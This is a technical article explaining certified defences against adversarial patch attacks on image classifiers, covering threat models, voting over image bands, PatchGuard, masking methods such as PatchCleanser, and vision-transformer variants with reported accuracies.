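# Extending certified defences against adversarial patches to other tasks, data, models and attacks

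## What a certificate against adversarial patches promises

An adversarial patch is a bounded region of an image whose pixels an attacker can set to any values to make a computer vision model give a wrong answer. In the physical world, the attacker can print the patch as a sticker and fix it to an object, so that it appears in photographs of the object. Most research on adversarial patches concerns image classifiers, which assign one label to a whole image. A certified defence adds to such a model a procedure for proving, one image at a time, that no patch of a stated kind can do harm.

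The usual example is a stop sign. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, computed a pattern of black and white stickers that looks like graffiti and stuck it on a real sign. A road-sign classifier they had built then classified the sign as "Speed Limit 45" in every laboratory photograph and in 84.8% of the video frames they filmed from a moving car. The pattern worked from many distances and angles because they optimised it over photographs taken under varied conditions.

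Cars on sale are harder to fool than that classifier. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published attacks on four car models from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack and vehicle, 28 had no effect, although some attacks worked every time on a particular car. One likely reason is that these cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it, so a sticker has to hide the sign throughout the approach. The attackers also had no access to the cars' software and designed their stickers on public models. Research on certified defences assumes a stronger attacker with full knowledge of the model and the defence.

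### The attack as a set

A proof about "any patch" needs an exact statement of which changes the attacker may make. That statement is the threat model. The version below follows Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *CrossCert*, and other papers differ from it mainly in notation. Let $x$ be the original image, $z$ any image whatever, and $p$ a grid of zeros and ones the size of the image, with ones inside the patch region. The attacker can produce the images in the set

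$$\mathcal{A}(x)=\{\,(1-p)\odot x+p\odot z \;:\; p\in\mathcal{P},\ z\in\mathcal{X}\,\}$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of regions open to the attacker, $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of all images, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Outside the chosen region the attacked image equals $x$. Inside it equals $z$, which can be anything. The patch may be as garish as the attacker likes, and this separates it from the older and more studied threat model in which the attacker changes every pixel of the image, but only slightly.

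The most common choice of $\mathcal{P}$ is one square of fixed size at any position. For example, a square of 32 by 32 pixels covers about 2% of a 224 by 224 image. It has 193 × 193 = 37,249 possible positions, and with 8 bits per colour channel each position allows roughly $10^{7398}$ fillings, far too many to try them all.

A certificate covers only the attacks within its threat model. A one-patch threat model excludes attacks that use two patches, or one patch slightly larger than the defender assumed. It includes smaller or oddly shaped patches that fit within the assumed square. The stop-sign attack used several stickers spread over the sign, so a certificate for one small square would not have covered it.

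### Why passing a test is not a proof

The first defences against patches tried to clean the image before classifying it. Digital Watermarking blanked out dense clusters of pixels that had an unusually strong influence on the classifier's error. Local Gradient Smoothing damped the image wherever neighbouring pixels differed sharply, as they do inside a typical patch. Both did well in their inventors' tests on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

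Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, repeated those tests, changing only the attack so that it took the cleaning step into account. The standard attack adjusts the patch step by step, each time in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. The earlier tests computed that direction as if there were no cleaning step. For Local Gradient Smoothing, Chiang and colleagues computed it through the smoothing itself. Digital Watermarking contains an operation with no usable derivative, so they treated that operation as leaving the image unchanged, but only when computing the direction.

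With a patch of 42 by 42 pixels, accuracy under attack fell from 78% to 14% for Local Gradient Smoothing and from 56% to 13% for Digital Watermarking. With a patch of 60 by 60 pixels, it fell to 3% and 5% respectively. The attacker could place patches only in the corners of the image, as in the original tests, so the drops were not due to better placement.

An attack designed with full knowledge of the defence is called an adaptive attack, and a definition shows why even a test with adaptive attacks settles less than it seems to. What a defender wants to know is the accuracy against the worst allowed attack,

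$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\;\min_{x'\in\mathcal{A}(x)}\mathbf{1}[f(x')=y]$$

where $f$ is the defended system, $y$ the true label, and the bracket is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A single successful attack on an image brings its score to 0. A test searches only part of $\mathcal{A}(x)$, and the smallest value in a part can never be lower than the smallest value in the whole. Tested accuracy is therefore an upper bound, and nobody knows how loose it is until a stronger attack turns up.

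The same pattern appears in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 11 patch defences for object detectors, the models that find and label each object in a scene. Adaptive attacks could still get past many defences that had withstood ordinary attacks, though a few defences held up fairly well. Zheng and colleagues say the most robust of the defences that work by locating the patch held up because its large, complicated model makes a good direction of attack hard to compute. That is a real obstacle, but a crude approximation was enough to get round a similar one in Digital Watermarking.

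Chiang and colleagues then built the first certified defence against patches, which shows how a proof can cover a set of patches too large to search. For a given patch position, every pixel inside the patch may take any value from 0 to 1, and every pixel outside keeps its known value. The defence uses these ranges to calculate a range for each number in the network's first layer, then in the second, and so on to the final scores. If the lowest possible score of the true class exceeds the highest possible score of every other class, no patch at that position can change the answer. The proof is complete if this holds for every position.

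The ranges grow looser from layer to layer, and training a network to keep them tight lowers its accuracy considerably. On CIFAR-10, which contains 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes, with a 5-by-5-pixel patch, the defended networks correctly classified 33.9% of unattacked images, 29.1% under the attack that Chiang and colleagues tried, and provably 24.9% under any attack within the threat model. These figures are low, but no future attack within the threat model can reduce the last one. The method needed too much computation for ImageNet. Most later defences prove robustness by voting over many small parts of the image, or by using a set of masks in which at least one covers any possible patch.

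### What a defence can prove, and how to count it

A certificate is a proof, for one input, that no attack within the threat model can make the defended system's output violate a stated property. Two properties are in common use. Certified recovery means that the system still returns the right answer under attack: for every $x'$ in $\mathcal{A}(x)$, the output is $y$. Certified detection asks for less. If an attack changes the answer, the system must raise an alert:

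$$\forall x'\in\mathcal{A}(x):\quad g(x')\neq g(x)\;\Rightarrow\; v(x')=\text{true}$$

with $g$ for the answer and $v$ for the alert. After an alert the system may give no answer at all. An attacker who cannot obtain a wrong answer may thus still be able to set off the alert every time. Where a person can take over, that may be tolerable. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, point to the fully driverless car as a case where it is not.

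Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked inputs that the defended system answers correctly. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that it answers correctly with a proof that the answer stays correct under every allowed attack. The table shows how two invented defences, one for recovery and one for detection, handle ten invented test images.

| Images | Recovery system, no attack | Proof of recovery | One test attack on it | Detection system, no attack | Proof of detection |
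|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | right | yes | fails | right, no alert | yes |
| 7 | right | no | fails | right, no alert | yes |
| 8 | right | no | succeeds | right, but alert | no |
| 9 | wrong | only that the answer cannot change | not needed | wrong, no alert | no |
| 10 | wrong | no | not needed | wrong, no alert | no |

The recovery system has a clean accuracy of 80% and a certified accuracy of 60%. Its accuracy under the test attack is 70%, because its answer for image 7 remains correct. Image 7 may withstand every attack, or a different attack may make the answer wrong, so the accuracy against the worst attack is either 60% or 70%. The system's answer for image 9 is provably stable but wrong. The image counts as certified under the definition in *CrossCert*, which requires only that the answer stay the same, but certified accuracy must exclude it. Certified accuracy can never exceed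 clean accuracy, because $\mathcal{A}(x)$ includes the unaltered image.

The detection system's certified share is 70%, higher than the recovery system's, but on each of those seven images an attacker may be able to force an alert and leave the user without an answer. Its clean accuracy is also 70%, because image 8 set off an alert with no attack present. Not counting that false alert as an error would raise the figure to 80%.

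Papers differ in how they count false alerts. *Minority Reports Defense* (McCoyd, Park and colleagues, 2020), the first certified detection defence built on masks, counts an unattacked image as correct only if the label is right and there is no alert. On CIFAR-10, again with a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, a sensitive alert gave 77.6% certified accuracy and 78.8% clean accuracy. A more tolerant alert raised clean accuracy to 92.4%, almost that of the undefended model, but lowered certified accuracy to 43.8%. A detection defence whose reported clean accuracy ignores false alerts can therefore appear to combine the higher clean accuracy with the higher certified accuracy.

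Real recovery figures are similar to the invented ones. On ImageNet, against one square patch covering 2% of the pixels at any position, PatchCleanser has a clean accuracy of 83.9% and a certified accuracy of 62.1%. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal also ran the Minority Reports method with the same masks. Its certified detection reached 74.3% at its best setting. When they tuned the alert so that clean accuracy was around 84%, certified detection was about 60%. That is roughly the same as PatchCleanser's certified accuracy, so accepting detection, a weaker guarantee than recovery, gave no gain at that setting.

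The 62.1% is a share of a labelled test set. Computing it requires the true label of each image, which nobody has for a new photograph, and images that no attacker has altered. The second requirement matters. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove in *MRCert* that if a clean image has the usual mask-based certificate and a patch then changes the base model's prediction, the patched image can never get that certificate.

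### From one setting to another

In early 2023, Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues reviewed 17 certified defences in *Certifiably Robust Perception Against Adversarial Patch Attacks*. Fourteen were for image classification, two for object detection and one for semantic segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel. Most covered a single patch of around 2% of the image, and only a few had shown useful results for two patches or for a patch above 10%. Attacks on a self-driving car, the survey's motivating example, could exceed both limits, since an attacker can put up several stickers and each one fills more of the image as the car approaches. The defences with the best accuracy needed 10 to 100 times the computation of an undefended model.

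Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues listed more unsolved problems than solved ones. The unsolved problems included tracking objects over time, working out a vehicle's position from camera images, and handling three-dimensional point clouds, the sets of measured points that laser scanners produce. They also included the complete driving system, in which perception is one module among several. The researchers left open whether a proof for the complete system would be easier, because several robust modules might support one another, or harder, because of the added complexity. Classification has dominated writing about vision defences, certified or not. Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025) compared their survey, *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, with ten earlier ones, nine of which left out object detection.

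Every certificate described so far holds four things fixed: the task, which determines the possible outputs and which of them count as correct; the kind of data; the model; and the set $\mathcal{A}(x)$. Extending a defence to a new setting changes at least one of them. The old proof may still hold unchanged, or it may need a new definition for its claim to make sense. For instance, a point cloud has no fixed grid of pixels, so "unchanged outside one region" needs a new definition, and an attacker might add or remove points as well as alter them. For each change, the question is which parts of the proof still hold, how much accuracy is lost and how much computation is added.

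*CertVLA* (2026) begins to extend certified defence from single classifiers to machines that act. It covers vision-language-action models, which control robots from camera images and written instructions. *MRCert* takes a first step towards certifying images that may already carry a patch, a gap the survey did not list.

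## How the two main proofs work and what they require

The defence by Chiang and colleagues calculates ranges by bound propagation. A layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights $W$ and adds up the results. If each input can lie within some distance $r$ of a central value, each output can lie within $|W|\,r$ of its own central value, where $|W|$ is $W$ with its minus signs removed. The calculation treats the inputs as unrelated, which makes the ranges too wide. Suppose the first layer computes both $u$ and $1-u$ from a pixel $u$ that can take any value from 0 to 1. Their sum is always 1, but the calculation gives it a range from 0 to 2. Training has to keep such errors small, and it is slow because every patch position needs its own pass through the network. A 5-by-5-pixel patch has 784 positions on a CIFAR-10 image. Training a five-layer network on every position would have taken Chiang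 and colleagues almost 15 days, so they used a sample of positions and reached a certified accuracy of 30.3%. The method was impractical for ImageNet images, which have tens of thousands of positions.

Of the 17 defences that Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues surveyed, only this one uses bound propagation. The others work from small parts of the image, use masks, or do both. Their proofs rely on knowing which pixels each of the base model's predictions depends on, rather than on tracking numbers through the network.

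### Voting over parts

A patch sits in one place, so if the base model is given only a small part of the image at a time, most parts do not contain the patch. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) bases a proof on this, using vertical bands $s$ pixels wide and as tall as the image. One band starts at every column, and bands that reach the right edge continue from the left, so an image $w$ pixels wide has $w$ overlapping bands. For each band, the base model classifies a copy of the image that is blank outside the band. The defended system returns the label with the most votes.

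A patch $m$ pixels wide covers columns $i$ to $i+m-1$, and the band that starts at column $j$ covers columns $j$ to $j+s-1$. They overlap when neither ends before the other begins, that is, when

$$i-s+1\;\le\; j\;\le\; i+m-1 .$$

There are $m+s-1$ such values of $j$. All other bands contain the same pixels as before the attack, so the base model's labels for them do not change.

Let $n_c(x)$ be the number of bands that vote for label $c$. The attack can change this number by at most $m+s-1$. In the worst case, every touched band had voted for the leading label $c$ and now votes for a rival $c'$. The leader loses $m+s-1$ votes and the rival gains as many:

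$$n_c(x')-n_{c'}(x')\;\ge\; n_c(x)-n_{c'}(x)-2(m+s-1).$$

If the leader is more than $2(m+s-1)$ votes ahead of every rival on the clean image, the right-hand side is positive and the leader stays in front under every attack, which completes the proof. A lead of exactly $2(m+s-1)$ allows a tie. Levine and Feizi break ties in favour of the label that comes first in a fixed list, so this lead is still enough if the leader comes before its rivals in the list.

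In an image 224 pixels wide, with bands 25 pixels wide, a patch of 42 by 42 pixels touches 42 + 25 − 1 = 66 of the 224 bands. The leading label must therefore be ahead by more than 2 × 66 = 132 votes. If only two labels receive votes, 179 to 45 is just enough, because the worst attack turns it into 113 to 111. A vote of 178 to 46 could end in a tie at 112. When the other votes are scattered over many labels, the leading label needs fewer votes. With 150 votes against 10 for the runner-up, it keeps at least 84 against at most 76.

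This argument doesn't depend on the patch's height, so the certificate covers any change within 42 neighbouring columns over the full height of the image, which is much more than a 42-by-42 square. Levine and Feizi also tried square blocks, for which the patch's height does matter. A 75-by-75 block contains about as many pixels as a 25-pixel band, and a 42-by-42 patch would touch a similar share of them, 27% of the blocks against 29% of the bands. But there would be 50,176 blocks to classify instead of 224. Bands also gave higher certified accuracy on the two small-image datasets where both were tested, though only slightly on CIFAR-10.

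Derandomised smoothing is named after randomised smoothing, an older family of defences that average a model's answers over random changes to the input. An earlier defence by Levine and Feizi kept randomly scattered pixels and blanked the rest. A patch is more likely to overlap scattered pixels than a compact block. On an 8-by-8 image with a 3-by-3 patch, four scattered pixels include at least one patch pixel 46% of the time, while a 2-by-2 block overlaps the patch 25% of the time. There are also far too many sets of scattered pixels to try them all, so that defence has to estimate the vote from a sample, and its guarantee holds only with high probability. Bands are few enough that the system can run the model on every one and count the votes exactly. On CIFAR-10 with a 5-by-5 patch, scattered pixels certified 13.3% of images, a random sample of bands certified 50.4%, and the full set of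 32 bands certified 57.4%.

The choice of band width involves a trade-off. Wider bands give the base model more to go on, but the patch touches more of them. Levine and Feizi measured this on CIFAR-10, again with a 5-by-5 patch:

| Band width (pixels) | Bands touched, of 32 | Lead needed | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | more than 10 | 72.6% | 50.9% |
| 4 | 8 | more than 16 | 84.0% | 58.1% |
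| 8 | 12 | more than 24 | 90.7% | 52.9% |
| 11 | 15 | more than 30 | 92.3% | 45.1% |

With bands 11 pixels wide, only a nearly unanimous vote can be certified. At 12 pixels, the patch would touch half the bands and could turn even a unanimous vote into a tie. The same limit applies to patch size. On a 224-pixel image with 25-pixel bands, a patch 88 pixels wide touches half the bands, so, ties aside, no lead is large enough for a certificate.

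On ImageNet, with the patch and band widths from the worked example, Levine and Feizi reached a clean accuracy of 44.6% and a certified accuracy of 13.9%. The base model often cannot pick the right class out of 1,000 from a narrow strip of the picture. Several later defences kept the bands and improved these accuracies by using vision transformers, a newer type of network, as the base model.

### Using the position of the bad parts

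The parts a patch touches are always neighbours, but counting votes makes no use of this. *PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) presents an aggregation rule that does, along with a faster way to obtain the parts. In a convolutional network, each score before the final averaging step depends on a limited square of pixels, called its receptive field. In ResNet-50, a standard network, that square is 483 pixels wide, more than the whole image. In BagNet, a variant with smaller filters, it can be 17 pixels wide or less, and a single run of the network produces the scores for all the squares. An image took 12 milliseconds to process with BagNet and 388 with bands.

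If the receptive fields are $r$ pixels wide and lie $d$ pixels apart, a patch $m$ pixels wide touches at most

$$\left\lceil \frac{m+r-1}{d}\right\rceil$$

of them in each direction, where the brackets mean rounding up. With $r=25$ and $d=1$ this is the band count again. With fields 17 pixels wide and 8 pixels apart, a 32-pixel patch touches at most 6 in each direction. BagNet with 17-pixel fields gives a grid of 26 by 26 scores for each label, and the attacker controls at most one window of 6 by 6 in it.

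PatchGuard treats each score as evidence for its label and sets negative scores to zero. For each label separately, it finds the window with the most evidence, deletes that window and adds up the rest. The label with the highest remaining total wins. In symbols, with $e_c(g)$ for the evidence for label $c$ at grid position $g$, and $v$ for any window, the total is

$$T_c=\min_{v}\sum_{g\notin v}e_c(g),$$

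because deleting the strongest window leaves the smallest remainder.

Let $v^*$ be the window the attacker controls. For a wrong label $c'$, the minimum $T_{c'}$ is no larger than the evidence that remains after deleting $v^*$. The attacker can't change that remainder, so it gives an upper bound on $T_{c'}$ that can be computed from the clean image, however high the attacker pushes the scores inside $v^*$. For the right label, removing evidence can only lower the total, so the worst the attacker can do is set all of that label's evidence in $v^*$ to zero, which gives a lower bound. The image is certified if, for every possible $v^*$, the lower bound for the right label is above the upper bound for every wrong label.

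On ImageNet with a patch covering 2% of the image, Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues obtained a certified accuracy of 14.0% with bands and a majority vote. Replacing the vote with the deletion rule raised this only to 15.7%. Using BagNet with the deletion rule raised it to 26.0%, with a clean accuracy of 54.6%. BagNet's certified accuracy also depends on the rule. Clipped BagNet, an earlier defence that limited the size of the scores without deleting any, had a certified accuracy of 7.1%. Part of that gap arises because PatchGuard's networks were also trained on the certification condition.

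*Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers* (Metzen and Yatsura, 2021) states the voting proof in a general form that is easier to apply to other settings. For each patch location $l$, let $R(l)$ be the set of parts that a patch there can affect. The proof assumes that all of these parts give no support to the right label and full support to every wrong one. If the right label still wins for every $l$, no attack can succeed. The only condition on the aggregation rule is that more support for a label never lowers that label's total. A plain vote count and PatchGuard's $T_c$ both meet this condition.

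For a plain vote count, the general form gives a sharper test than "twice the number of touched parts". The right label must lead among the parts outside $R(l)$ by more than the number of parts inside it. Suppose the right label in the worked example has 170 votes and a single rival has 54, spread evenly across the image. The lead is 116, short of the 132 that the first test requires. But any 66 neighbouring bands already include at least 15 votes for the rival, which the attacker cannot gain a second time. The right label therefore leads by at least 80 votes in the 158 untouched bands, more than the 66 touched votes can overturn, so the image is certified. Metzen and Yatsura found that the sharper test typically raised the certified accuracy of the same model by about 3 percentage points.

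### Covering masks and detection

Voting over parts lowers clean accuracy because the base model sees only a small part of the input at a time. Covering masks leave most of the input visible and hide only a small area, large enough to contain the patch. Because the defender does not know where the patch is, the system tries masks in many positions, chosen so that at least one hides the patch completely.

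Minority Reports, by McCoyd and colleagues, uses this idea for detection. For a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, the method slides a grey mask of 7 by 7 pixels over the image one pixel at a time and classifies every masked copy. Because the mask is two pixels wider and taller than the patch, a 3-by-3 block of neighbouring mask positions hides the patch completely. Each 3-by-3 block votes for a label if all nine copies receive that label, and otherwise abstains. If all the votes go to one label, the system returns it. If two labels have votes, it raises an alert.

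An image has a certificate if every block votes for the right label $y$. Wherever an attacker places a patch, one block consists entirely of copies that hide it. Those copies are identical to the masked copies of the clean image, so the block still votes for $y$. If no other label has a vote, the system returns $y$; otherwise it raises the alert. A single abstaining block would break the proof, because an attacker could put the patch where that block's masks hide it and leave $y$ without any vote. The image border needs similar care, because nine masks hide a patch in the corner only if masks can extend past the edge. If all masks have to stay inside the image, only one does.

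Because all nine labels must match, ordinary mistakes by the base model make many blocks abstain. McCoyd and colleagues therefore also used a softer rule, in which a block votes for a label if the base model's average confidence in it, ignoring the lowest of the nine values, is above a threshold. Moving this threshold produces the trade-off between clean and certified accuracy described in the previous section. They trained the base model on images with a randomly placed square blanked out. Accuracy on whole images was 92.5% with or without this blanking, but the defence hardly worked without it.

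### Two rounds of masks and recovery

Disagreement among the predictions for the masked copies does not show which label is correct. At least one masked copy hides the patch, but it may be the only one. The attacker may make all the others agree on a wrong label, so a majority vote is unreliable. PatchCleanser, by Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, identifies a trustworthy copy by adding a second mask.

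The masks come first. If masks start $d$ pixels apart, a mask needs to be $m+d-1$ pixels wide to leave no gap for a patch $m$ pixels wide. A patch that sticks out of the right side of one mask must start at least $d$ pixels after that mask does, which is where the next mask begins. To use $k$ masks along an image $n$ pixels wide, the defender sets

$$d=\left\lceil\frac{n-m+1}{k}\right\rceil .$$

For a 224-pixel image, a 32-pixel patch and six masks in each direction, $d$ is 193/6 rounded up, or 33, and each mask is 32 + 33 − 1 = 64 pixels wide. The masks start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160; the last one is moved back to end at the image's edge. Together, the two directions give 36 masks of 64 by 64 pixels, each hiding 8% of the image.

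The system then classifies an image in these steps:

1. Classify the image once under each of the 36 masks. If all 36 labels agree, return that label.
2. If they do not, take each mask whose label differs from the most common one. Leave that mask in place, add each of the 36 masks in turn, and classify again. If all of these copies receive the label that the first mask gave alone, return that label.
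3. If no label passes step 2, return the most common label from step 1.

If the first mask hides the patch, adding a second mask should not change the model's prediction. If the first mask misses the patch, one of the second masks will hide it, and the prediction should change. PatchCleanser's theorem gives a condition that guarantees both outcomes.

Let $F(x;a,b)$ be the base model's label for image $x$ under masks $a$ and $b$. When $a=b$, there is just one mask. The theorem says that if

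$$F(x;a,b)=y\quad\text{for all masks } a \text{ and } b,$$

then the system returns $y$ for every attacked image $x'$ in $\mathcal{A}(x)$. For the proof, let $h$ be a mask that hides the patch in $x'$. Under $h$, the attacked and the clean image are the same, so

$$F(x';h,b)=F(x;h,b)=y\quad\text{for every mask } b.$$

A wrong label would have to come out of one of the three steps, and each of them rules it out:

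- In step 1, the copy under $h$ receives $y$, so if all copies agree, they agree on $y$.
- In step 2, suppose that a mask $a$ gives a wrong label. One of the second masks is $h$, and the copy under $a$ and $h$ receives $y$. The labels therefore do not all match the wrong one, and the system does not return it.
- In step 3, suppose that the most common label is wrong. The copy under $h$ then differed from it, so step 2 examined $h$. With $h$ in place every second mask gives $y$, and the system would already have returned $y$ in step 2.

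The proof uses no margin and no count of touched parts, and it holds even if the attacker controls 35 of the 36 first-round labels. However, the base model must label every masked copy correctly. With 36 masks, that means 36 one-mask copies and 630 two-mask copies, or 666 in total. A detection certificate that relies on single masks requires correct labels on only the 36 one-mask copies, which helps to explain why Minority Reports, at its best setting, certified more ImageNet images than PatchCleanser with the same masks.

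Certifying an image requires labelling all 666 masked copies, but classifying a clean image usually requires only the 36 from the first round, because their labels agree. Using fewer masks is faster, but each mask must then be larger. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal used this approach to cut the time per ImageNet image from 672 to 79 milliseconds, but certified accuracy fell from 62.2% to 44.3%. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) avoids the second round by arranging the masks so that several hide each possible patch.

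Masking needs only one copy of the image with the patch fully covered, so it remains useful against patches far too large for voting. When Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal tested derandomised smoothing on ImageNet with a patch 96 pixels wide, it certified no images, because a patch that wide touches at least half the bands. PatchCleanser still certified 20.5% of images against a patch of 112 by 112 pixels, a quarter of the image. At that size, each mask must be 130 pixels wide and hides a third of the image, so the main limitation is how well the base model recognises what is left.

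### What a new setting has to answer

Both proofs require an input that the attacker can change only within limits, a way to make copies of that input with parts left out, and a base model that can handle those copies. Neither proof is specific to objects, colours or images. Someone who wants to use them elsewhere has to answer five questions.

Both proofs assume that the attacked input equals the original at every position outside some region. The mask proof requires masks built for an assumed patch size. If the masks are 64 pixels wide and 33 pixels apart, a patch one pixel wider than planned can start at pixel 32 and stick out of both the first mask and the second. The band proof, by contrast, uses the patch size only when computing the certificate, so the same 224 votes give each image its own limit. For example, a lead of 200 votes is safe against patches up to 75 pixels wide. For several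 patches at once, the band proof must count more touched bands, and the mask proof needs masks for every combination of positions.

The number of parts a patch can corrupt depends on every step from input to answer. ResNet-50's scores form a grid, as BagNet's do, but a patch can reach nearly all of them, so the grid offers no protection. Preprocessing can cause the same problem. If a system uses the average brightness of the whole image to adjust it before cutting it into bands, a patch can change that average and thereby alter every band. This would break the equality of touched and untouched copies, on which both proofs depend. A vote requires that the patch reach fewer than half the parts. Masks require only one copy out of reach, provided that the base model is right on all the copies that the condition lists.

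The proofs don't establish how well the base model works on what remains, but the number of certificates depends on it. Models still classify photographs of large objects well when areas are missing. Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues deleted each possible 8-by-8 window of BagNet's 26-by-26 scores in turn on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. For 91.5% of the images, the answer stayed right whichever window they deleted.

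Normally trained networks often misclassify traffic signs when part of the sign is masked. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) applied PatchCleanser to German road signs in 43 classes, with a patch covering 2.4% of the image. Two normally trained networks classified 97.9% and 99.2% of the unmasked signs correctly, but the defence certified only 1.7% and 4.8%. In the smaller network, a mask at the border caused errors on about 3% of the signs, while a mask over the centre caused errors on 50 to 59% because it hid the digits or the symbol. None of the 651 speed-limit signs received a certificate. Against actual patches, the defence slightly reduced accuracy, from 76.1% for the same network without it to 72.8%.

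Saxena and colleagues then trained the networks on signs covered by random pairs of the defence's own masks, with extra weight on the centre. Certified accuracy rose to 53.5% and 60.0%, while clean accuracy with the defence fell by 0.6 and 2.4 points. They trained each network only once and tested on 2,000 images, but a difference of more than 50 points is too large to be chance. The theorem, masks and procedure stayed the same. However, training helps only where the visible pixels are enough to identify the sign. If the visible parts of two signs are identical, no network can tell them apart, so the two signs cannot both be certified.

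A proof based on small parts also needs an aggregation rule that limits the influence of a corrupted part. BagNet normally averages its scores, and since a score can be arbitrarily large, one corrupted part can outweigh all the others. Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues found that successful patches do produce unusually large scores for the wrong label. Counting each part as one vote caps its influence, and so does deleting the strongest window. PatchCleanser instead lets a patch control almost every copy and relies on complete agreement among the copies that hide the patch. A new task often has its own way of merging partial results, which needs the same scrutiny as the model.

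The voting theorem proves only that an answer is stable, so it needs no true label, and a user can apply it to a received image that may already carry a patch. Being one patch apart is symmetric, so if the received image has a large enough lead, the system would have given the unpatched version the same label. The mask condition supports the same inference if all 666 copies of the received image agree, within the limit that *MRCert* proves for patched images.

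"The same answer" has a simple meaning only for a classifier. A segmentation model also has to label the pixels that the patch covers, so before anyone can prove that its output stays correct, they have to decide whether those pixels should be labelled as the patch or as the object behind it.

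## Changing the model architecture, and the cost of certification

A defence can control which pixels influence each prediction by limiting how far information spreads between the network's layers, or by blanking parts of the image before the network runs. This choice determines whether the certificate still holds when someone replaces the network with a newer one.

### Defences inside and outside the network

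Clipped BagNet and BagCert modify the network itself. Like PatchGuard, both run a network with small receptive fields once to score every small square of the image. Clipped BagNet takes an already trained BagNet and limits its scores before averaging them. Metzen and Yatsura built BagCert on their general form of the voting proof, and it trains its network for the certificate from the start. It replaces most of a ResNet's 3-by-3 filters with 1-by-1 filters, which do not mix neighbouring positions. Its last layer turns every score into 0 or 1, and the network predicts the label with the highest sum.

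A jump from 0 to 1 has no useful slope for training to follow. Metzen and Yatsura therefore use the jump to make predictions and the slope of a smooth curve to adjust the weights. Training maximises

$$\min\Big(\min_{c\neq y}\frac{S_y-S_c}{N},\;M\Big),$$

where $S_c$ is the sum for label $c$, $y$ is the right label, $N$ is the number of squares and $M$ is a cap. The inner term is the lead that the certificate checks. The cap stops training from enlarging leads that are already big enough.

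On CIFAR-10 with a 5-by-5 patch, BagCert reached 86% clean and 60% certified accuracy, and certified all 10,000 test images in 43 seconds. Derandomised smoothing took 788 seconds with square blocks and 28 seconds with bands, but bands fail against wide, flat patches. When each band is 4 pixels wide, a patch 24 pixels wide and one pixel tall touches 27 of the 32 bands, and the band version's certified accuracy fell almost to zero. BagCert kept at least 40% certified accuracy for every 24-pixel rectangle that Metzen and Yatsura tried.

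In BagCert, the number of squares a patch can touch depends only on the filter sizes, so the proof still holds after the model is retrained on new data. It no longer holds if the model is replaced with an ordinary ResNet. PatchCleanser, Minority Reports and derandomised smoothing blank out pixels before classifying the image, so their proofs hold for any classifier that always gives the same label to the same image.

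### Why vision transformers suit voting over parts

A vision transformer cuts the image into squares, usually 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the square's position. Attention layers then let each token use information from every other token. A transformer can therefore drop the tokens for the blank area around a band and connect the visible ones in its first layer, whereas a convolutional network has to process the blank area and needs many layers to connect distant pixels.

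Salman, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, used this to improve derandomised smoothing. Their system, Smoothed ViT, adds the position information, drops every token that lies wholly in the blank area and passes the rest on. The choice of tokens depends only on where the band is, so an attacker cannot influence it and the vote-counting proof is unchanged. These are their results on ImageNet with a patch of 32 by 32 pixels, 2% of the image:

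| Base model | Band width (pixels) | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Seconds per 1,024 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 19 | 51.5% | 18.3% | 149.5 |
| Wide ResNet-101-2 | 19 | 61.4% | 28.1% | 694.5 |
| ViT-S | 19 | 63.5% | 31.6% | 14.0 |
| ViT-B | 19 | 69.3% | 38.3% | 31.5 |
| ViT-B | 37 | 73.2% | 38.2% | 58.7 |
| ViT-B, every tenth band | 19 | 68.3% | 36.9% | 3.2 |

The best earlier result at this patch size was PatchGuard's 26.0% certified accuracy, with 54.6% clean accuracy. ResNet-50 and ViT-S give the clearest comparison of architectures, because they are similar in size (26 and 22 million weights) and Salman and colleagues used the same bands for both. ViT-S had 12 points higher clean accuracy and 13 points higher certified accuracy. Salman and colleagues' ResNet-50 also beat the 13.9% certified accuracy that Levine and Feizi reported, partly because its training was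 stopped before it overfitted. Not all of the progress since 2020 is therefore due to transformers.

Widening the bands from 19 to 37 pixels lets the patch touch 68 of the 224 bands instead of 50, so certification requires a lead of more than 136 votes instead of more than 100. Certified accuracy hardly changed, because ViT-B classified the wider bands more accurately. On CIFAR-10, however, Salman and colleagues found the same steep trade-off as Levine and Feizi.

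The time saved comes from processing fewer tokens. A 224-pixel image has 14 columns of tokens, and a 19-pixel band touches two or sometimes three of them. Each band therefore needs about 15% of the tokens, so 224 bands should take about as long as 34 full runs. The measured time was 33 times that of an undefended ViT-B. Using only every tenth band reduced this to three to four times.

### Being right on masked images

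PatchCleanser's proof works with any model, but the model has to be trained to classify masked copies accurately. The usual method, Cutout, blanks two 128-by-128-pixel squares at random places in each training image. Each square hides a third of the image, far more than one of PatchCleanser's own masks. For Smoothed ViT, Salman and colleagues trained on images in which only one random band was visible.

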